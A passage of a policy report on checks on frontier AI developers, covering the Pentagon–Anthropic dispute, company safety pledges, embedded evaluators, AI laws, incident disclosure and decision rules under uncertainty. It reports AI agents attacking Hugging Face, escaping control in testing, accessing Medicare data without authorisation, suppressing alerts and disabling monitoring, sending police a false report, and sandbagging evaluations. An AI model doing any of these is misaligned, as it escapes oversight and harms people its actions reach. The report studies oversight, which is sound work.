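### What one case can show

The dispute provides direct evidence of which checks operated and how quickly.

| Check | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's refusal | The Pentagon turned to other companies | OpenAI's deal came within hours, but moving classified work took about seven months |
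| The district court | Lin suspended the measures, then struck most of them down | 17 days and 171 days after the lawsuit |
| The appeals court | The judges declined to suspend the exclusion, then upheld it | 30 days and 200 days after the lawsuit |

The seven-month figure comes from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which reported that the migration was nearly finished in September. So one company's refusal caused a delay, which would have been shorter if the Pentagon had relied less on Claude. Congress contributed little. The law Lin applied required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent left this out.

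Seventeen days is fast for a court. But several agencies had cut off Claude within days of Trump's post, and a seizure of power can succeed or fail in hours. Courts working at this speed can restrain a government that obeys them, but they would probably be too late to stop an AI-enabled coup.

The cost to Anthropic was uncertain but potentially large. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The $200 million contract was small by comparison, about a quarter of one percent of what the company raised when it listed its shares in November. A supplier that depended on the Pentagon for half its income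 might well have given in.

The case can't show how often these checks would hold. If courts block measures like these 20% of the time, the chance that two independent courts would split, as these did, is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The chance is also 32% if courts block them 80% of the time, and it is 50% if they block them half the time. A split therefore barely helps to distinguish weak courts from strong ones, and these two courts were also applying different laws.

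The case became public because a company refused. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. When a supplier agrees to everything, there is no lawsuit and usually no news. No one outside the government knows whether the Pentagon would have used Claude for mass surveillance, or whether it now uses another company's model for that, so it is unclear whether the refusal prevented anything or only changed the supplier.

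Very capable AI could shift the balance of power toward either the company or the government. If one company's system were far ahead of the rest, the Pentagon couldn't replace it in seven months, so the company's refusal would be a much stronger check. But a few executives would also have power over the country's defence, and the government would have a much stronger motive to seize the system under the Defense Production Act.

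Researchers could learn more from the disputes that never reach court. If Congress required agencies to report the usage limits in every AI contract, along with every request to remove one, they could count how often suppliers refuse to remove a limit and see what happens to those that do refuse.

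## The record of company promises and AI laws

Contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon are mostly secret, but frontier developers also make promises in public, and some legislatures have written similar promises into law. Nobody can yet tell whether these promises and laws have made a catastrophe or a seizure of power less likely, though it is easier to check whether they have been adopted and followed.

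### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that it had kept its promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

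OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

Companies did well on some promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average for that promise was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%.) Only Anthropic reported a programme to detect insider threats, one of the few promised measures that could help stop an employee from planting a hidden loyalty in a model.

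A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. High scores can be misleading too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

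Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't show what the promises achieved. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments. If so, those companies mostly promised the White House what they were already doing.

### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, used to commit the company to pausing training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

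Anthropic's reason for the change fits the stag hunt, since a company that pauses while its rivals race may give up its lead without making anyone safer. But a promise that lapses in a close race doesn't bind companies when they are most tempted to cut corners. Nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from changing its policy.

Written pledges were also a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. That same week it refused to give up its limits on military use, at a potentially huge cost. In November it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, although it had already dropped its pledge to pause. One company's behaviour over nine months can't show how much pledges matter in general, but it suggests that researchers should record what companies do as well as what they have promised.

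### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to the access employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an evaluator with no other ties to Anthropic.

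OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

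| What an employee might have | What the evaluators have |
|---|---|
| Conversations with any colleague | Apollo may freely interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| The company's internal messages | No access to Slack, where employees talk to one another |
| Time to follow a problem wherever it leads | An agreed scope, and in two cases a fixed period of weeks or months |

OpenAI has therefore admitted outsiders as promised, but has not yet given them the access it promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and considers all four organisations good choices, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety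 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is a fair reason to start small, but Altman didn't say OpenAI would do so when he made the promise in September.

Evaluators' freedom to publish is as important as their access. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want to approve whole reports.

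Apollo's terms partly address this problem. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, and they would then at least know that information is missing.

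An earlier investigation shows how dependence on a company can influence evaluators even without a formal veto. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted and redacted their report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this.

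### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and it sets no terms for how evaluators should work.

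ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as support for its commitments under the Accord. The claim is plausible, but pilots that satisfy the Accord can still fall short of Altman's pledge, because he specified a level of access and the Accord doesn't.

Wang and colleagues had warned against this kind of vagueness after studying the 2023 commitments. They recommended stating exactly what would count as keeping each promise and having companies publish a report after, for example, six months. On that schedule, reports on the Accord would be due by the end of March 2027. Without such reports, researchers will probably have to search the companies' websites for evidence again.

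### Trusts, foundations and boards

Some AI companies have set up bodies intended to put their mission ahead of profit. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Amodei cites the trust as an example of accountability, but gives no case in which it changed a decision. Version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but this doesn't show whether the trustees supported dropping the pause pledge, opposed it or said little about it.

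If a trust never publicly overrules its company, the trust may be weak, or the company's executives may avoid proposals it would reject. It is similarly hard to tell whether soldiers would refuse an illegal order if they never receive one. Anthropic could make its trust easier to assess by publishing the trustees' advice on major safety decisions, perhaps after a delay.

OpenAI had a much clearer test in November 2023, when the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned five days later. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Employees would have less of this leverage if AI came to do most of their work.

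OpenAI later turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits everyone when they make decisions about safety and security. This gives the two states a specific rule to enforce, though it may be difficult to prove what directors considered. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 are some evidence that it will accept delays for safety, but executives may have chosen them without pressure from the board.

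### What the laws require

Mandatory rules for frontier developers are very new. The table covers the main duties and dates.

| Law | What developers must do | When duties start | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
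| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with powers to enforce from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |

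Amodei classes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped pass in early 2026, as transparency legislation, along with the California and New York laws. Such laws require companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. They are like a requirement that airlines publish their maintenance plans, whereas Amodei now favours rules closer to aircraft certification.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge from its framework, as Anthropic did from its policy, without breaking the law. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, usually every three months, according to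 National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law does not require an independent audit.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be a much larger sum for any of the leading companies. By December 2026 the EU had held enforcement powers over these models for only four months. It has also postponed its separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

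In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, ranked the French company Mistral last for safety in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Europe has some of the strictest rules, but American companies that sell models there have to follow them too, so comparing companies by location won't show whether European law works.

### California sues OpenAI

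On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, in the most prominent attempt so far to enforce the law against a frontier developer. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, two kinds of claim much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without the oversight it had told the public it provided.

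OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 incidents would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from breaking the law, which could cost far more.

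According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after sending it a subpoena, but the state is still struggling to learn the basic facts. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, a company can publish a lot about its incidents without giving a regulator enough information to count them.

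### From incident to disclosure

The time between an incident and its disclosure is a useful intermediate outcome, because it can be measured in days and several laws already set deadlines for disclosure. The result depends heavily on whether the time is counted from the incident or from its discovery, as one OpenAI case shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public data through a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The press was reporting it by 23 September.

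| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | June to August | 32 to 91 days |
| From discovery to telling the government | August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| From telling the government to press reports | 10 to 23 September | 13 days at most |

The ranges are wide because this report dates the first two events only to the month. The Australian government was unaware of the access for 72 to 101 days.

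Under a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, OpenAI would have been on time only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have been late either way. But even if OpenAI had reported the access within an hour of discovering it, the Australian government would not have known about it for at least 32 days. Deadlines that start at discovery don't shorten this first delay, which depends on how well a company monitors its agents. They could lengthen it, because a company has nothing to report if it doesn't look for incidents.

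The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, about ten days after the attack began. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, so its own monitoring doesn't explain the speed. The difference between the two cases is therefore better evidence of how quickly the victims noticed than of OpenAI's willingness to disclose.

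Average disclosure delays can also make a company look worse as it becomes more open. Suppose a company discloses ten incidents, each ten days after it happened. It then searches its old records, finds another ten, and discloses each 90 days after it happened. Its average delay rises from 10 days to 50. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring time to discovery separately from time to disclosure, and by grouping incidents by the month in which they happened. They would also have to allow for incidents from recent months that nobody has found yet.

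The best way to measure time to discovery would be to stage incidents. An evaluator could secretly have an agent leave its test environment for a harmless dummy website and record how long the company takes to notice. Because the evaluator would know about every staged escape, the results would include those the company missed. Twenty such drills a year would show whether a company's monitoring was improving. METR has already helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring, so the idea is plausible. In October, OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so monitoring needs such tests.

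### Complying with the wrong rule

A company can meet every deadline without addressing the most serious risks. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The access to Australian health data appears to meet neither definition. If so, OpenAI could have complied fully with that part of the law without telling California about the access.

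Amodei warned that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort under Anthropic's own safety policy. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and the warning suits a company that prefers flexible rules. But the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose a policy has 20 requirements, and one of them would remove 25% of the total risk while the other 19 would together remove 5%. The remaining 70% comes from dangers nobody thought to list. A company that meets only the 19 minor requirements would have a compliance rate of 95% but remove 5% of the risk, while one that meets only the important requirement would have a compliance rate of 5% and remove 25%.

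OpenAI has asked California to close a gap in SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Medicare incident well, but not another recent incident, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report. A list of dangers drawn up after the first incident would therefore have missed the second. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups against five frontier developers, cites both incidents.

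## Choosing policies before the evidence arrives

The incidents involving Medicare and the Philadelphia police show how hard it is to list AI dangers in advance. Legislators therefore face an evidence dilemma. If they write a law now, they have to guess what the next incident will look like, but if they wait for it, it may do far more damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, says that rules based on limited evidence may even do harm. But an earlier edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), says that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risks if AI capabilities leapt suddenly.

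The dilemma is worse for seizures of power than for most dangers. A government can still investigate a plane crash and change the rules afterwards, but the people who stage a successful coup then control the evidence about it.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and warns that too high a standard can make the missing evidence harder to get. Newsom had some sympathy with this view. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, he said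 that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to publish. After its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and a clean record can end suddenly. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

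Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They put these next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and invite readers to match each quotation to its source, which isn't easy.

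The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was asking for more proof of something researchers had largely established, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about AI-enabled coups. The ozone hole is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. These cases show that a demand for evidence can serve an industry's interests, but the demand may still be reasonable.

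Casper and colleagues add that five of Bommasani's co-authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had business ties that their article did not disclose. The group's later work lists such interests. But pointing to commercial interests can't settle this argument, since some people who want stricter rules, such as Amodei, also run AI companies.

The critique distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence.

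Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would have to register their most capable systems, commission outside risk assessments, document their computing power and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Courts could compare a developer's paperwork with that of its competitors. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, by having a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that address some of the others.

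Bommasani's group agrees with much of this. It acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and it has made its own recommendations more specific. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. It would also protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. A researcher who tries to break a safeguard to test it usually violates the company's terms of service and risks a ban or a lawsuit.

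The two groups disagree more about which companies the rules should cover and what would justify stricter ones. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, at least for process rules, because the worst result of covering the wrong company is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such thresholds alone. It also wants researchers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. That test is sensible for a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, but harder to apply to an automated army, because it would require knowing how often human soldiers would refuse an illegal order, and nobody does.

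### Rules for harms that never come

Other critics worry more about the harm done by rules against dangers that never appear. The engineer prof serious argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) that rules against speculative harms can entrench mistaken assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the real risks. In prof serious's view, governments should instead build the technical capacity to notice harm and step in quickly.

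*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives the example of legislators in Utah and Washington who want companies that offer AI companions to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. It is unclear whether this helps, and people who see constant reminders may start to ignore important ones. Frazier complains that many state laws provide too little support for collecting data on whether they work. They also lack sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

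High compliance costs can also favour large companies, increasing the concentration of power that some of these laws are meant to prevent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties only on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Frazier, startups dispute that this threshold spares them the burden.

Watching closely and acting quickly is a good plan for harms that people can notice and repair. It would have worked well for Bing Chat, but it would work badly for a hidden loyalty in military drones that is discovered only after an army has bought them.

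### When waiting is better

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when it pays to wait. Suppose a danger is real with probability 10%, and a rule would then avert a loss of 60. The rule costs 5 whether or not the danger is real. Compared with never having the rule, adopting it now is worth, on average,

0.1 × 60 − 5 = 1

A government that waits pays nothing unless a warning arrives. Let w be the probability that, if the danger is real, a clear warning comes early enough to adopt the rule. The government then pays 5 to avert a loss of 60, a gain of 55. Waiting is therefore worth

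0.1 × w × 55 = 5.5w

This is more than 1 when w is above about 18%, so the government does better to wait even if a timely warning is fairly unlikely.

Now suppose the rule imposes a burden of only 1. Adopting it immediately is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, and waiting is worth 0.1 × w × 59 = 5.9w, where w is the chance of a timely warning. Waiting is better only if w is above about 85%, so a government that expects a timely warning half the time should adopt the light rule now and hold back the heavier one. This supports the distinction between process and substantive rules, as long as the process rules really are light.

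The example leaves out how hard it can be to repeal a rule. If officials and companies come to depend on the rule and its total cost rises from 5 to 7, adopting it now loses 1 on average, so waiting is better even if no warning is possible. Easy repeal strengthens the case for adopting the rule now. Suppose that whenever the danger is imaginary, this becomes clear halfway through, and the government drops the rule and saves half its cost. The average cost falls to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75, so adopting the rule now gains 3.25 on average, and waiting is better only if w is above 59%. A sunset clause can therefore justify a rule that would otherwise be premature, provided that someone collects the evidence in the meantime.

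Warnings can also be false. If a false alarm occurs in 10% of cases without danger, waiting adds another 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45 to the expected loss, and the threshold for the expensive rule rises from 18% to about 26%.

In deciding whether to act early or wait, how fast people learn matters as much as the cost. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. AI policy seems closer to the second case because models change faster than laws. However, some dangers of AI are much quicker to study than the climate.

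Nobody knows w, the 10% or the 60 for a real policy. People who must choose without these numbers tend to use one of four decision rules.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a grave danger does not justify inaction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's version, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, and concludes that the worst possible outcomes of AI would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the least costly ways to reduce a risk.

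When either choice could lead to a catastrophe, it is unclear which one is more cautious. A worldwide halt to AI training might prevent a loss of control, but whoever enforced it would need the power to inspect every large data centre, and could abuse that power.

It can also justify almost any cost if the possible loss is large enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents a growth model in which society would give up a substantial share of its consumption to remove an extinction risk that seems "almost negligible". In the earlier example, if the loss were a million instead of 60, a rule costing 5 would be worthwhile at any probability above one in 200,000. The rule would therefore be justified at one in 20,000 but not at one in two million. Hardly anyone can tell which of those probabilities is right, so whoever chooses the estimate effectively decides the policy.

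### Transparency first

Another approach is to make companies disclose what they know and adopt binding rules only if the disclosures show a need. This was Amodei's position until 2026, and it is the idea behind California's SB 53. In the example, disclosure raises w, the chance of a timely warning. Suppose a disclosure law costs 0.5 and raises w from 30% to 60%. Waiting with the expensive rule in reserve is worth 1.65 without the law and 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8 with it, while adopting the expensive rule now is worth only 1.

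Disclosures are more useful if outsiders can compare and check them. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standard, independently verified system for tracking the harm AI does.

Transparency rules are also more likely to pass in the United States than stricter ones. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours sees signs that veto-proof majorities might support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. It thinks a strong standalone bill would be much harder to pass over President Trump's opposition.

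But disclosure laws affect only part of w, the chance in the example that a warning leads to a rule in time, because a government can receive a warning and still do nothing. Companies also write most of the disclosures themselves. An executive who has planted a hidden loyalty in a model will not mention it in a quarterly risk summary, though a protected whistleblower might report it.

### Rules with a trigger

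Legislators can save time by agreeing in advance how to respond to warning signs. An if-then commitment requires certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, a proponent of the idea. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, the company could release it only if even determined users would reliably fail to get that advice. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be this dangerous can still agree on the commitment, because it imposes little burden if the capability never appears.

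Passing a law in advance can save a lot of time. Suppose the warning signs appear at a random moment in the three years before a disaster. If it takes 24 months to pass a law, the warning comes early enough one time in three. If the law already exists and companies need three months to put the safeguards in place, the warning comes early enough 92% of the time. But if evaluators detect the dangerous capability only 70% of the time, the chance of responding in time under the existing law falls to 64%.

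The main weakness of this approach is that it can be hard to tell when a trigger has been met. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have sometimes performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Triggers based on the computing power used in training are also becoming less useful, because developers can now improve a model's results by using more computing power each time it answers. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, so they sensibly strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, without confirming that the model had crossed it.

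People also disagree about who should set the triggers. Transformer argues that governments should make companies write such commitments and keep them, because experts don't yet know enough to put specific ones into law. But a company might drop a trigger that became inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

A capability threshold can be the wrong trigger for rules against power concentration, because a coup depends on who controls the AI as well as on what it can do. A rule could instead require courts and legislators to approve further military automation once an army could carry out an attack with, say, fewer than 50 people. Inspectors would need to know how many people each operation required, and armies would probably want to keep that secret.

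Legislators also have to decide what ends a rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a rule can fix one outcome only by leaving another uncertain. If a pause lasts until the risk falls below some ceiling, it might go on for years longer than anyone expected. If it has a fixed end date, the systems might still be dangerous when it ends.

### Policies for many futures

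Analysts can also look for policies that do tolerably well whatever happens. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method in which analysts test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails. The people involved don't have to agree on a forecast first.

The table is a small version with four futures, using the earlier invented numbers. The rule still costs 5 and fully prevents the danger it covers. A government that waits adopts the rule if a warning comes in time. Resilience might include more secure software, several suppliers of military AI, and courts that can meet within hours. It costs 2 and halves the loss from any danger that the rule doesn't prevent. Each figure is the total loss, including the cost of the policy. A policy's regret in a future is its loss minus the smallest loss any of the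 policies would have produced in that future.

| Policy | No danger | Danger, warning in time | Danger, no warning in time | Danger the rule doesn't cover | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Rule now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 33 |
| Resilience now, rule if warned | 2 | 7 | 32 | 32 | 27 |
| Rule and resilience now | 7 | 7 | 7 | 37 | 7 |

Adopting both the rule and resilience is not the best policy in any of the four futures, but it is never more than 7 worse than the best. The main reason is the future with a danger that the rule's drafters didn't foresee, a common situation in AI policy.

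The result depends heavily on which futures the analyst includes. Without the unforeseen danger, the rule alone would do best, with a largest regret of 5. The method also leaves out how likely each future is, so the recommendation would still be to spend 7 even if the chance of any danger were one in a billion. Resilience can halve a loss only if society can recover, and a lasting dictatorship might leave nobody able to start the recovery.

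Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove a related result about the pace of development. In their model, a company and a regulator learn about a technology in two ways. Scaling it up reveals its effects but can't be undone, while waiting reveals some of them but delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gains than society does.

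The policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets each new cap based on what it has learned. The company can always go slower than the cap, but because it has less reason than society to fear the harm, it will do so only if it has learned something that would make society want to slow down too. A tax works less well. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that the worst case under a simple tax on research is a company just optimistic enough to keep paying it and carry on, whereas a hard limit would stop that company.

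Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This matters because companies may not believe in a limit if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

The proof assumes a single company and a regulator that can measure how far the company has scaled up and stop it at the limit. The guarantee does not hold for two rival states that cannot enforce a cap on each other, so the result is more useful for a national law than for a treaty. Even for a national law, officials would have to decide what to measure.

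### Questions for an untested proposal

All four decision rules depend on judgements that an advocate can skew towards a favoured policy. A reader can guard against this by checking which steps between adopting a policy and its final outcome are supported by evidence. For example, someone who cites refusal rates as proof that law-following AI would stop a coup still needs evidence that refusals would prevent one.

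It also helps to ask what would count against the proposal, preferably before any results come in. If a supporter of chip controls says that China falling further behind proves the controls work, and that China catching up proves the United States needs tighter ones, no result could change that person's mind. A supporter of mandatory testing could make a fairer claim by promising to drop the policy if, after three years, evaluators still miss half of the faults that inspectors planted in models.

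A reader should then ask who gains from the policy and who supplied the evidence for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, distinguishes issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the choice to the policy they support, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens it. Much of what the public knows about frontier AI comes from companies acting as issue advocates. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies it would presumably oversee, praised the idea. Their praise is a reason to ask which stricter alternative they would be avoiding, though it doesn't prove that the body would be weak.

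Whether a government can reverse the policy matters too. Legislators can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Reversibility is usually an advantage when the evidence is weak, as the effect of the sunset clause showed, but it can be a drawback in a safeguard against rulers. A ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons is most valuable when a leader wants to lift it, so it should be hard to repeal, even though this makes any mistakes in it harder to correct.

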